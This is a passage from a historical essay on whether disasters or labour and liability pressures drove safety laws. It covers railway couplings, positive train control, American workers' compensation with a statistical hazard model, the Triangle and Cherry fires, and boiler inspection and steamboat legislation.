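What he gave up mattered most to railway workers. Men commonly stepped between British wagons to couple them, and could be crushed between the buffers if the wagons moved. The present rail regulator's *175 years making Britain's railways safer* (2015) puts deaths among railway workers, from all causes, at 788 in 1874 and 734 in 1887. Nine times as many workers died in 1887 as passengers at Armagh, but they died one or two at a time. Channing had told the Commons in 1886 that a safer coupling would cost about £1 a wagon. The Trades Union Congress and the railwaymen's own congress had repeatedly asked for stronger powers for the Board. Hansard records that in the debate of 2 August 1889 the MP Walter McLaren blamed the loss of the coupling clause more on the private owners of railway wagons than on the railway companies.

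Eleven years later, Parliament passed the *Railway Employment (Prevention of Accidents) Act, 1900* (Irish Statute Book, 1900), which let the Board make rules for dangerous railway work.

American railways had the same problem, and Congress dealt with it in 1893 without a disaster prompting it to act. The usual American coupling was an iron link that fitted into a socket on each car. A brakeman stood between the cars as they came together, guided the link in by hand and dropped a pin through it. Brakemen also ran along the roofs of moving freight trains, in all weathers, to turn a brake wheel on each car. Eli Janney patented a coupler in 1873 that locked by itself when two cars met, like two hooked hands, and George Westinghouse had an automatic air brake by then.

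Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer, took up the brakemen's cause in the 1870s after watching one of them lose fingers while coupling cars. He wrote to newspapers, spoke wherever people would listen, and became a state railroad commissioner in 1883. Railroad companies doubted that air brakes could stop long freight trains safely, so the Master Car Builders' Association, the industry's engineering body, held trials at Burlington, Iowa, in 1886 and 1887. In the early trials, the front brakes gripped first and the rear cars slammed into those ahead. Westinghouse improved his valve, and by the end of 1887 his brake worked on a fifty-car train. The same year, the association adopted Janney's type of coupler as its standard.

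The remaining problem was getting every company to fit automatic couplers. Freight cars travelled over many companies' lines, so a company that bought the couplers gained little until the others did the same. Its brakemen also faced extra danger when they had to join two different kinds. Several states passed coupler laws in the 1880s, but a state could not set a standard for the whole country. President Benjamin Harrison told Congress in December 1892 that railways were using 47 different styles of coupler.

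By then Congress also had national figures. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, counted 1,972 railway workers killed in the year to June 1889 and 2,727 in the year to June 1893. For the year to June 1891, Harrison gave 2,660 killed and 26,140 injured, and attributed nearly 16 per cent of the deaths, or about 420, to coupling. In 1886, before the Commission had begun to count, Channing had assured the Commons that men in American coupling accidents mostly lost fingers.

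Harrison had first asked for a law in 1889, saying that railwaymen faced a danger "as great as that of a soldier in time of war". The railway workers' unions, known as brotherhoods, petitioned and lobbied alongside Coffin. The Safety Appliance Act of March 1893 required automatic couplers on cars used in interstate traffic, and enough power brakes on each train for the driver to control it without brakemen on the roofs. It also stopped companies from arguing in court that a worker injured by an illegal car had assumed the risk. The deadline for compliance was 1898, which the Commission later extended to August 1900. By the early 1900s coupling killed fewer than half as many workers a year as in 1893, although the railways employed many more people.

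The 1893 Act supports the labour explanation much better than the disaster explanation. But organised workers in Britain also wanted safer couplings, and their effort to get them failed within weeks of the worst railway accident the country had yet seen. The difference may be that the American industry had agreed on a standard coupler, while British wagon owners had agreed on nothing comparable. In March 1889 Hicks Beach was still saying he needed more information about couplings.

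### Positive train control

In August 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on at Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The following year the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, recommended that the government look into a system that would stop a train when its driver did not. Like the British inspectors before 1889, the NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them.

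The modern form is called positive train control. A computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position, receives signal settings and speed limits by radio, and continuously calculates the train's stopping distance. If the driver is about to pass a red signal or enter a curve too fast, the computer warns the driver and then applies the brakes. Over the next half-century, the NTSB investigated more than 150 accidents that it judged such a system would have prevented. More than 300 people died in those accidents.

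Cost was the main objection to the system, and it was a stronger objection than any the British companies had in the 1880s. The Federal Railroad Administration, which had the power to make rules, estimated in 2010 that the system would cost about twenty times the value of its safety benefits. Three hundred deaths in fifty years is about six a year, far fewer than the number of people killed at American level crossings each year.

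On 12 September 2008 a commuter train at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had been sending text messages. Thirty-four days after the crash, President George W. Bush signed a law requiring positive train control. Both houses of Congress had already passed rail safety bills that dealt with this technology, the House in October 2007 and the Senate six weeks before the crash. Chatsworth is therefore a weaker candidate for a trigger than Armagh. Congress might well have passed some rail safety law that year or the next even without the crash, which probably sped up the law and made its deadline firmer.

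The deadline for main lines carrying passengers or the most dangerous chemicals was the end of 2015, and most railways were going to miss it. In May 2015 a passenger train entered a curve in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit and derailed, killing eight people. The system was not yet working on that track. Five months later Congress extended the deadline to 2018, with a further two years for railways that had made enough progress. The railways finished in December 2020. The law had come 38 years after the NTSB's recommendation, and the railways took another 12 years to carry it out.

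### East Palestine

On 3 February 2023, 38 cars of a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, and some caught fire. Three days later officials had the vinyl chloride, a toxic gas, in five of the cars burned off. About 2,000 people had to leave their homes, but no one died. An overheated wheel bearing caused the derailment. Positive train control was operating on the line, but it was not designed to detect overheating bearings. Trackside detectors had measured the bearing at 38°F, then 103°F, and finally 253°F above the air temperature, by which time it was too late to stop safely. Federal rules did not set the spacing of these detectors or the temperature at which a crew must stop.

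Senators from both parties introduced the Railway Safety Act within a month. It would have required rules for detectors, raised fines and set a minimum of two crew members, which the large freight railways had long opposed. A Senate committee approved it 16 to 11 in May 2023, but neither chamber voted on it before that Congress ended in January 2025. Members of the House introduced a new version soon afterwards. The Federal Railroad Administration had made a two-person crew rule under its existing powers in April 2024.

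Hicks Beach in 1889 and Congress in 2008 both had a tested remedy and a bill that others had already worked on, and the deaths prompted legislators to pass the laws within weeks. The sponsors of the Railway Safety Act had to write their bill after the derailment and argue about its contents while public attention faded. It must have been easier to abandon the bill because nobody had died, but the Penistone accident killed 24 people in 1884 and led to no law either, even though a government bill was before Parliament that year.

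## Statistical studies of adoption: workers' compensation in the American states

The Penistone and Chatsworth crashes killed almost the same number of people, but legislators passed a law only after Chatsworth. The two cases differed in so many other ways that comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Workers' compensation allows a better comparison. By 1921, forty-two of the forty-eight American states had compensation laws, nearly all passed in 1911 or later. Mississippi came last, in 1948. Because states adopted the laws at different times, researchers can look for what the early adopters had in common.

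### The rising cost of liability

As more states limited employers' defences, more workplace accident cases reached state supreme courts. Excluding cases involving trains, these courts decided 154 in 1900 and 490 in 1911. Over the same years, insurers' premiums for employers' liability and personal accident policies rose from $63.7 million to $225.3 million in 1967 dollars.

The premium figures need some care because they include policies that workers bought for themselves, and they rise when more employers buy cover as well as when the price goes up. The court figures are a better sign of uncertainty, because when both sides know how a judge will rule, they usually settle to save legal fees. Fishback and Kantor therefore read the increase in appeals as evidence that employers and workers no longer knew what a claim was worth.

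In Washington State the change came from judges. No bill aimed at the three defences passed there, but in 1902 the state supreme court ruled that an employer who broke a safety law could not argue that the worker had accepted the danger. In 1905 it ruled that "reasonable" safeguards, which the law required, meant all the safeguards needed to prevent accidents, so any machine that hurt someone counted as badly guarded. The court heard six employers' liability cases in 1904, 35 in 1905 and 53 in 1910. By then, insurance for a new plant with every safety device cost $1.50 per $100 of wages, up from 45 cents.

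Ohio's legislature weakened all three defences, mostly in an Act of 1910. Payments to married men in the county around Cleveland rose by about 16 per cent after the Act took effect. W. G. Wilson of the insurer Aetna testified that premiums had risen by 100 to 500 per cent, and denied that insurance companies had lobbied for the Act in order to charge more. If both figures are roughly right, employers were paying much more for insurance and little of the increase was reaching injured workers.

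### Unions, employers and insurers

Unions had asked for these liability laws but were disappointed by them. Around 1900 the American Federation of Labor (AFL), the main national union federation, wanted to remove employers' legal defences and leave workers free to sue. But many injured workers still got nothing, and much of what employers paid went to insurers and lawyers, whom one union statement called "parasites pure and simple". The AFL changed its position and endorsed workers' compensation in 1909, and the National Association of Manufacturers endorsed it in 1911.

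Kantor and Fishback's *How Minnesota Adopted Workers' Compensation* follows the bargaining in one state. Minnesota's labour bureau had suggested no-fault payments as early as 1892, without result. By 1908 the unions, the governor and the state bar association were pressing to curb employers' legal defences, and that December eleven employers formed an association in response. Within weeks its president, George Gillette, had agreed with the unions to ask for a commission on compensation. The unions promised to stop seeking changes to the liability laws in the meantime.

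The commission then split over the terms. Gillette wanted workers to pay a fifth of the insurance cost, and the labour member, William McEwen, could not persuade his own advisers that the benefits he proposed were high enough. The 1911 bill failed, but Minnesota passed a law in 1913. Employers had negotiated because they were at risk of losing their legal defences, and no mine explosion or factory fire played a part.

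Employers could not have offered workers the same bargain privately. Courts generally refused to enforce contracts, signed before an accident, in which workers gave up the right to sue. Twenty-eight states also had statutes against such contracts, though many of those statutes applied only to railroads. A worker could waive the claim in return for a payment after an accident, but this gave the employer little protection, because workers with weak cases would take the money and those with strong cases could still go to court.

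Insurers also wanted workers' compensation, as long as the state did not sell the insurance itself. Selling accident policies to individual workers was risky because the people most likely to buy were those who expected to get hurt. A law that made employers insure everyone on the payroll removed this problem and created a much larger market. Private insurers collected $114 million in compensation premiums in 1920, more than two and a half times what Fishback and Kantor estimate they lost in liability business. Insurers fought bills that included state funds, but seven states set up funds with a monopoly and ten set up funds that competed with private companies.

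### How the model works

Fishback and Kantor used a discrete-time hazard model to find out which of these pressures affected when states adopted a law. The model estimates the chance that a state without a compensation law will adopt one in a given year. It treats time as a series of steps (hence "discrete-time"), which suits legislatures because they could pass laws only when they met, and most met every other year.

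Suppose, as an invented example, that twenty states have no compensation law, and that ten of them have limited employers' defences and ten have not. In each of three years, two states from the first group and one from the second adopt compensation, and a state is no longer counted once it has adopted. The first group therefore has 10 + 8 + 6 = 24 opportunities to adopt and six adoptions, a yearly chance of 25 per cent. The second has 10 + 9 + 8 = 27 opportunities and three adoptions, or 11 per cent. The yearly chance of adoption is 14 percentage points higher in the states that limited the defences.

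That increase could still have another cause. If most states in the first group also had strong unions, the unions might account for all of it. One could check by comparing only states with equally strong unions, but with several possible causes there would soon be too few states left to compare. The model instead gives each circumstance a fixed weight and finds the weights that best fit the actual dates of adoption:

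ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance of adoption in that year, a is a constant, each x is a circumstance such as union strength, and each b is its weight. Using the logarithm of the odds on the left keeps the estimated chance between 0 and 1. The data follow each state from 1909 until its legislature first adopted a law, or until 1930 if it had not. Counting each state's years separately, they include 242 years in which a legislature met without having yet adopted one.

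### What predicted an early law

For a state that was average in every respect, the estimated chance of adoption was 4.3 per cent a year. The table shows how many percentage points each circumstance added to or subtracted from that chance while the others stayed the same. The figure for the liability law is the difference between having one and not having one, and the other figures are for an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical state was from the average. The t-statistic compares an estimate with its uncertainty, and researchers usually treat a value of about 2 or more as unlikely to be due to chance.

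| Circumstance | Effect on yearly chance (percentage points) | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Union strength index | +11.0 | 3.0 |
| Vote for Theodore Roosevelt in 1912 | +9.3 | 3.8 |
| Law limiting employers' defences | +7.9 | 2.3 |
| Share of workers in manufacturing | +7.6 | 1.8 |
| Output per manufacturing worker | +4.9 | 2.0 |
| Share of factory workers in plants of over 500 | +4.7 | 1.9 |
| Liability and accident premiums, relative to life insurance | +3.6 | 2.4 |
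| Growth in supreme court accident cases | +2.3 | 2.0 |
| Accident-risk index for manufacturing | +1.3 | 0.6 |
| Share of workers in mining | +0.2 | 0.1 |
| Life insurance premiums per worker | −0.8 | 0.5 |

All three measures of liability support the same conclusion. Some states had also passed liability laws that merely restated the existing rules, and these had almost no effect on the chance of adopting compensation. A legislature's interest in the subject was therefore probably not enough, and the law had to make accidents more expensive for employers.

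Fishback and Kantor used life insurance sales to measure the insurance industry's power in each state, and found that it had no effect on when states adopted workers' compensation once they controlled for industry, unions and other factors. Without those controls, insurers would seem to have had a good deal of influence, because premiums averaged $59 per worker in the states that adopted before 1913 and $31.90 in those that adopted after 1916. Insurers may still have mattered in particular states, because their support for compensation and their opposition to state funds could have cancelled out in the average.

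States with large and productive factories also acted earlier. Higher benefits would have raised costs more for small firms than for large ones, so some large employers may have hoped to gain an advantage over smaller competitors. Marvel made a similar argument about the owners of steam-powered mills.

Union strength had the largest effect, but it was measured indirectly. Fishback and Kantor had no membership figures for each state, so they took the national rate of union membership in each industry and weighted these rates by each state's mix of industries. A state whose employers had broken the unions would therefore score the same as a state with the same mix of industries and strong unions. The index probably reflects union pressure, but it could also reflect some other feature of the industries that unions had organised.

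The Roosevelt result deserves more suspicion. To measure support for Progressive reform, the economists gave each state a score that rises in a straight line from zero in 1908 to Roosevelt's share of the vote in 1912. The scores for states that passed laws in 1911 therefore depend on votes cast the following year. The score also rises in every state during the years when the first laws appeared, so part of its apparent effect may be that adoption became more likely over time.

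Even this method cannot fully separate the effect of liability costs from that of union pressure, because a state with a liability law may have had a stronger labour movement than its mix of industries would suggest. The estimates support both explanations but do not reliably show which mattered more.

The results are much less informative about disasters, because the model has no variable for them. The accident-risk index can't substitute for one. Fishback and Kantor built it from the premiums that different manufacturing industries paid in Ohio in 1923, weighted by each state's mix of factories. It changes only when workers move from one kind of manufacturing to another, so a fire that killed hundreds of people would not change it. Fishback and Kantor infer from the index's weak effect that public awareness of accidents mattered far less than liability, but the index doesn't measure awareness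 either. The share of workers in mining is a little more useful, since most large disasters happened in mines. It had practically no effect, so mining states in general were not quicker to act, though a particular disaster could still have hurried a particular state.

Earlier safety laws followed a partly similar pattern. Fishback (2006), in *The Irony of Reform*, looked at when states first regulated coal mines, from Pennsylvania's anthracite law of 1869 to Virginia's in 1912. States with more local miners' unions in 1880 tended to act earlier (a correlation of −0.55 with the year of the law, where −1 would be a perfect match), as did states with more coal workers (−0.49). But states with more miners had more explosions, so disasters could also explain these correlations. Fishback concluded that large coal companies mostly tried to limit regulation and weaken its enforcement. In manufacturing,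 states with larger factories adopted safety laws earlier.

### The Triangle fire and the Ives decision

On the afternoon of 25 March 1911, fire broke out at the Triangle Waist Company, which made women's blouses on the top three floors of a ten-storey building in New York. Workers on the ninth floor ran to exits that the company had illegally locked or that were blocked by machinery. The fire brigade's ladders reached only the seventh floor. The fire killed 146 people, most of them women, and some died jumping from the windows.

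New York passed a compulsory workmen's compensation law for dangerous trades in 1910, and the state's highest court struck it down on 24 March 1911, the day before the Triangle fire. The U.S. Department of Labor's *The New York Factory Investigating Commission* includes workmen's compensation among the reforms that the fire made possible, but the earlier law makes that claim hard to accept as it stands.

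The law had come from a commission that the legislature set up in 1909, after the unions had again failed to get a stronger liability law. According to *Ives v. South Buffalo Railway Co* (Werner, 1911), the judgment that struck down the law, the commission gave four reasons for replacing the old system, and no disaster was among them. The old system was wasteful and uncertain and set workers against employers; it satisfied almost nobody; it worked worst in dangerous trades; and workers in those trades could not afford adequate insurance of their own.

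The commission had modelled its bill on Britain's Act of 1897. Judge Werner called the resulting law "plainly revolutionary" because it required employers to pay even when they had done nothing wrong. He observed that the European countries with such laws had no American-style written constitution to limit their legislatures. The New York court held that the law took employers' property without due process.

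The decision probably did more than the fire to shape compensation laws in other states. To avoid having their laws struck down too, most states made them optional for employers but penalised those who stayed out by taking away the three defences. New York amended its constitution and passed a new compulsory law in 1913.

The fire could have helped pass that amendment. Brandon J. Broderick, a law firm, argues that the decision and the fire, coming a day apart, increased the pressure for reform. This is plausible and consistent with the dates. But the people who had wanted the 1910 law still wanted one, and by 1912 all three main parties in the presidential election supported compensation. The fire played no part in New York's first law, which preceded it, and at most brought the second forward.

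The Triangle fire's effect on factory safety was much greater. More than 100,000 people joined a funeral procession on 5 April, and reformers formed a Committee on Safety to lobby the legislature. Their timing was lucky, because the state capitol had caught fire a few days after the Triangle fire. On 30 June the state created the Factory Investigating Commission, led by two powerful legislators, Robert Wagner and Al Smith. In its first two years the commission heard 472 witnesses and sent staff into 3,385 workplaces.

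The commission's own list of the laws it produced appears in Mission US's *Results of the New York State Factory Investigating Commission, 1915* (2020). It has eight laws from 1912, twenty from 1913 and three from 1914, and none of them concerns compensation. Several address what went wrong at the Triangle factory:

- fire drills, alarms and automatic sprinklers
- fireproof containers for waste, and a ban on smoking
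- better exits, and a limit on the number of people in a building

Many of the others have little to do with fire and cover washing facilities, ventilation, night work by women and the employment of children in canneries. At the first hearing the commission's lawyer, Abram Elkus, called poor sanitation and industrial disease "by far the most important" of its problems. As with black lung after Farmington, reformers used the attention from a disaster to address a slower and larger harm.

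Triangle is therefore a good example of a disaster that led to safety regulation, though New York had employed factory inspectors since 1883 and the locked doors were already illegal. Employers later attacked the new rules as costly and impractical. In 1915 their allies in the legislature passed several bills to weaken them, and the governor vetoed all but one.

### The Cherry mine fire

The evidence that a disaster prompted a compensation law is stronger for Illinois. In November 1909 a fire in the coal mine at Cherry killed 259 men and boys. The state set up a commission on employers' liability in 1910 and passed a compensation law in 1911. *105 Years of Workers' Compensation in Illinois*, a history by the law firm Horwitz Law, calls the fire the impetus for the law, which is consistent with the order of events.

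The order of events in Illinois can mislead, because many other states were taking similar steps without needing a fire like the one at Cherry. New York, Minnesota and Wisconsin appointed commissions in 1909. Six other states, including New Jersey, Ohio and Massachusetts, set them up in 1910, as Illinois did, and eight others passed their first general compensation laws in 1911.

Some states with terrible mine safety records were slow to pass compensation laws. The Monongah explosion in West Virginia killed about a hundred more people than the Cherry fire, but the state didn't pass a law until 1913. Pennsylvania, which had many more coal miners than any other state, waited until 1915.

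Fishback and Kantor do not list Illinois among the states that had limited employers' defences for workers in general, so it adopted compensation early without the change that their model links most directly to liability costs. The Cherry fire may have supplied the pressure that came from liability law in other states. But New Hampshire also acted in 1911 without a general law limiting employers' defences, and Illinois had strong unions, especially in its mines. Illinois would probably have passed a compensation law within a few years even without the fire, but the fire plausibly explains why it did so in 1911 rather than 1913.

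### Pittsburgh's year of accidents

In *Work-Accidents and the Law* (1910), the lawyer Crystal Eastman counted 526 deaths from work accidents in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, between July 1906 and June 1907. That was more than the 405 killed in the Triangle and Cherry fires combined. Most of the people she counted died alone or in small groups, in steel mills, on railways and in mines, and few people outside the county would have heard of them.

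Earlier studies had often blamed workers for a very large share of accidents, which helped employers in court. Fishback credits Eastman's book with moving opinion away from this view, and thinks more injured workers would probably have won payments under the old system once her findings became widely known. If so, her count of routine deaths would have added to the liability costs that were already pushing employers towards compensation. Eastman became secretary of the New York commission whose bill the court struck down.

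The book had no obvious effect on when the place she studied adopted workers' compensation. Pennsylvania passed its law five years after publication, when about half the states already had one.

### Why employers agreed

Historians who accept that employers backed compensation still disagree about their motives. Roy Lubove argued in 1967 that employers wanted to escape the liability system because courts and legislatures were increasingly favouring injured workers. The results on liability laws, premiums and court cases fit this account well.

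James Weinstein, writing in the same year, saw compensation as a way for big business to weaken the growing union movement. Some evidence for this comes from New York, where the commission hoped its bill would remove a source of conflict between workers and employers that was "pregnant with danger for the State". The link between union strength and early laws doesn't show whether he was right, because it would appear whether the laws came from employers who feared unions or from unions that wanted compensation.

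The fights over benefit levels count against the stronger form of Weinstein's argument. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Battles over Benefit Levels, 1910-1930*, found that benefits were higher where unions were strong and lower where dangerous industries had more to lose. In Alabama in 1919, a senator proposed paying injured workers 60 per cent of their wages, up to $17.50 a week. Employers protested, and the legislature settled on 50 per cent, up to $12. Unions in other states repeatedly asked for higher benefits. Employers had plenty of influence over these laws, but unions won some of the arguments too.

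Fishback and Kantor propose a further motive, based on wages. After compensation came in, the wages of non-union coal miners fell by enough to cover the whole increase in expected benefits, while union miners lost much less. On this view, employers could afford to be generous because many workers would pay for the benefits themselves, and unions pushed hard because their members would not. In the review *Origins of Workers' Compensation*, Aldrich (2001) expects their book to become the definitive study but asks how either side could have known in advance what would happen to wages. That is a fair objection to the wage motive, but it doesn't affect the findings on timing, because an employer in Washington State could see his insurance bill triple without being able to predict wages.

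John Fabian Witt's *The Accidental Republic* (2004) argues that the United States could have ended up with something other than workers' compensation. Americans had been trying other ways of dealing with accidents, including insurance societies run by workers and relief funds run by firms. The federal labour commissioner examined 461 company relief funds in 1908, and employers paid into 140 of them. The law gave employers little reason to contribute more, since an injured worker could still turn down the fund's money and sue. Rising liability costs can explain why employers wanted to leave the old system by 1910, but the choice of compensation to replace it also depended on what the courts would allow and on the laws that Germany and Britain had already tried.

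## Insurers' and engineers' records: boiler explosions and private safety rules

In the campaign for workers' compensation, insurers mattered mainly because of the premiums they charged employers. Boiler insurers also sent engineers into factories to examine boilers and tell owners what to repair. They did this in Britain and the United States before most governments inspected factory boilers, so boilers are a good case for testing whether insurance can make work safer without a law.

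Boilers rarely burst in the eighteenth century, when few worked at more than 10 pounds of pressure per square inch. Engineers then began building them for more than 30 pounds, and many owners let people who did not understand the danger run them. The historian Peter Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, describes bricks placed on safety valves to raise the pressure, and a twelve-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers. By his figures, recorded explosions killed 209 people in the 1840s, 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. Better recording explains part of the rise, but deaths also grew faster than the horsepower of the country's stationary engines. From 1863 to 1868, boiler explosions killed 390 people, compared with 244 passengers killed in railway accidents.

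### What a boiler insurer does

An insurer that covers boiler explosions saves money by preventing them, so it sends an engineer to examine the boiler for corrosion, cracked plates and faulty gauges, and gives the owner a list of repairs. It sets the premium according to the risk, sends the engineer back at intervals, and refuses to renew the policy if the boiler becomes dangerous. Because its engineers see thousands of boilers, they can learn much faster than any single mill owner which designs fail.

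The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* argues that insurers often have better information than officials and stronger reasons to use it, because they pay for losses they fail to prevent and must compete for customers.

American boiler insurance began in 1866 with the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Fifty years later the underwriter Frank Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, reported that inspection took about half of all premium income. In 1915 inspectors found 178,992 defects and classed 22,077 of them as dangerous. Fitch gave a formula for the yearly premium in dollars:

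premium = 25N + L + 2M + 0.10MN

Here N is the number of boilers, M is the cover in thousands of dollars, and L adjusts for the cost of reaching plants in different districts. An owner with two boilers and $10,000 of cover would pay 50 + 20 + 2 = $72, plus the district adjustment. A small customer therefore paid mostly for inspection and overheads, which took $50 of the $72, while the other $22 went towards possible losses.

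### The Manchester association

In 1851 the engineer William Fairbairn told an inquest that an association under local authorities or the government should keep registers of boilers. Within two years he had ruled out the government. In January 1855 he and 271 steam users founded what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler, and the association's inspectors examined their boilers and gave advice. Fairbairn wanted both to prevent explosions and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

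At first the association refused to offer insurance because it thought cover would make owners careless. Rivals began selling inspection and insurance together in 1859 and took much of its business. In 1864 it gave in and agreed to pay if a boiler it had inspected exploded.

According to Grace's Guide, the association recorded 44 explosions in the year to 1896, only one of them in a member's boiler. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because careful owners were more likely to join. A parliamentary committee heard in 1870 that the firms paying for inspection were mostly those that kept their boilers in good order anyway.

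### Uninsured boilers and other people's losses

In 1870 fewer than 20,000 of Britain's estimated 100,000 to 200,000 boilers were under independent inspection. Insurers had little power over the worst boilers they inspected. Charles Thompson, chairman of the National Boiler Insurance Company, told the committee that his company could only refuse to renew the policy on a dangerous boiler. He knew of owners who had kept using such boilers, sometimes with disastrous results.

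American railways left most of their locomotive boilers uninsured, and these had an especially bad record. Fitch had good reason to praise private inspection, but he thought locomotive explosions had become noticeably rarer after the Interstate Commerce Commission began to regulate how railways designed, built and inspected these boilers.

Competition on price weakened inspection further. Some British owners insured their boilers for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, only to get a cheap inspection. Bartrip found that insurers with so little at stake sometimes didn't think it worth sending an inspector. Owners also disliked stopping production so that an inspector could examine the inside of a boiler. Henry Hiller, also of the National company, said that in such cases the company had to drop the customer or inspect only the outside.

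Insurers had even less reason to think about workers and bystanders. Hartford's early policies covered only the boiler, machinery and buildings, up to a limit, so the company paid nothing under them for a death. A death usually cost the owner little too, because employers could rely on the legal defences that the compensation laws later replaced. A boiler-maker told the British committee that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion".

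In Philadelphia, an insured boiler exploded and killed a child, and the parents sued Hartford, whose inspectors had certified the boiler. The judge in *Bradley and Wife v. Hartford Steam-Boiler Inspection & Ins. Co* (1883) told the jury that the company owed the parents nothing unless its inspection had been negligent, and that passing a type of cast-iron boiler head in general use was not in itself negligent. The jury found for the company. Under that rule, an insurer faced little risk from bystanders' lawsuits over a weak design that was in general use.

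New liability and compensation laws later gave insurers more reason to care about these deaths. Fitch noted that the laws had increased the claims an explosion could bring, and by 1916 policies covered deaths and injuries as well as property.

### Why Parliament chose inquiries

In 1869 three MPs introduced a bill to have the Board of Trade set up a system for registering and inspecting boilers. Board members of one boiler insurance company travelled to London to lobby against it, and the sponsors withdrew it in August without a debate. A Commons committee took up the question the following year. Nine of its members represented Lancashire constituencies, and its chairman, John Hick, was also on the committee of the Manchester association.

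The committee rejected compulsory inspection in 1871. It thought preventable explosions were too rare to justify inspection, and that owners would take less care once someone else had approved their boilers. The first reason had some force, since boilers killed about 70 people a year in the 1860s, compared with about a thousand in coal mines. The second was much like the Home Secretary's objection to mine inspectors in the 1840s. The committee wanted an official investigation after every explosion, and wanted owners to have to prove that the explosion had been beyond their control.

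Parliament took another eleven years to pass even part of this. The private inspection bodies were one obstacle. Another was that the Home Office and the Board of Trade had each insisted in the 1860s that boilers were the other's responsibility. Trade unions showed no interest until the mid-1870s, when they asked for certificates of competence for boiler-minders.

The 1882 Act required owners to report explosions and let the Board of Trade hold inquiries, but did not require inspections or certificates. A similar bill was already before the Commons in January 1881, when an MP raised an explosion at Batley in Yorkshire that had killed sixteen people. Hugh Mason, president of the Manchester association, sponsored the legislation. Union leaders supported him because an 1880 law had made employers liable for more accidents, and an inquiry could help show who was at fault. An 1890 Act extended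 the inquiries to boilers in mines, homes, British ships and government service. Unions also backed several bills in the 1880s for compulsory inspection, certification or insurance, but all of them failed, largely because the private bodies opposed them.

Deaths were falling before the 1882 Act. Boiler explosions killed 49 people in 1878, 37 in 1882 and 24 in 1884. Boiler makers had begun to use mild steel, which was stronger than wrought iron, and had improved their riveting. Private inspection probably helped too, but these figures don't measure its effect.

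Bartrip uses this history against MacDonagh's model, in which an intolerable harm drives the state to act. If a defender of the model argued that boiler deaths were not intolerable because Parliament tolerated them, then no unregulated danger, however deadly, could count as evidence against the model.

### Steamboats before and after two laws

Congress had already tried holding boiler owners responsible for explosions and had abandoned the approach. In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people. The Senate had already passed a safety bill, and the House acted after the accident. The Act of July 1838 treated any explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them.

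The Act also required an inspection every six months but set no standards for it. The boat's owner paid the inspector $5 per inspection, and inspectors had no other income from the work. According to Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (1994), many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent.

Engineers had a better idea of what to require. The government had paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. Between 1831 and 1836 its team blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. But the Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts from it in another report, which had a print run of 10,000.

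The Steamboat Act of August 1852 was much stronger. It set up a federal inspection service and required its inspectors to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Under this test, a weak boiler would leak or split without the force of expanding steam. The Act also limited pressure to 110 pounds per square inch and required licences for engineers and pilots. It dropped the 1838 rule on negligence, at the owners' request.

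The figures below come from multiplying Langlois and colleagues' yearly death rates by their traffic estimates. They cover only boiler explosions on the western rivers.

| Period | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years before the 1838 Act (1828–37) | About 610 | 22 |
| Ten years before the 1852 Act (1842–51) | About 1,170 | 9 |
| After the 1852 Act (1853–60) | About 580 | 3 |

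Twice as many people died in the ten years before the second law as in the ten years before the first, but traffic had grown even faster, so each journey was much safer. One improvement was the "doctor pump", which kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was docked. Older pumps ran off the paddle shaft and stopped when it stopped, so the water level fell and the fire weakened the exposed metal.

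Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect from the 1838 Act, but a sharp drop in explosions after 1852. Their estimates imply that, with the traffic of those years, there would have been about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860 if earlier patterns had continued. There were 47. The doctor pump spread just before 1852 and could account for part of the difference. But they found no significant change when they tested 1848 and 1850 as turning points, so the stronger 1852 law probably saved lives.

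The timing of these laws gives mixed support to the idea that disasters triggered them. The 1852 Act came thirty-three days after the wreck of the *Henry Clay* on the Hudson, which killed at least seventy people. In April 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,700 people in the deadliest maritime disaster in American history. The boat had a badly repaired boiler and far too many passengers. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) links the *Sultana* disaster to the next major Act, which centralised enforcement, but Congress did not pass that Act until 1871.

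### Brockton and the boiler code

Factory boilers on land stayed largely outside federal law. Hartford counted 170 boiler explosions across the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881). Sawmills and other woodworking plants had the most explosions.

In March 1905, according to the New England Historical Society, the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shut down its new boiler for maintenance and went back to an older one. The older boiler exploded, and the four-storey factory collapsed and caught fire, killing 58 people and injuring 117.

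Hartford had insured and inspected the boiler. The fault was a crack in a lap joint, where the edges of two iron plates overlapped. Each change of pressure bent the joint slightly, and a crack could grow between the plates where nobody could see it. Engineers knew of this danger. In December 1897 *American Machinist* had carried an account of another boiler with a crack that, its author thought, no inspector could have found without cutting the boiler to pieces. The problem needed rules on how makers built boilers and how long owners could keep using old ones, since more visits from an insurer would not have solved it.

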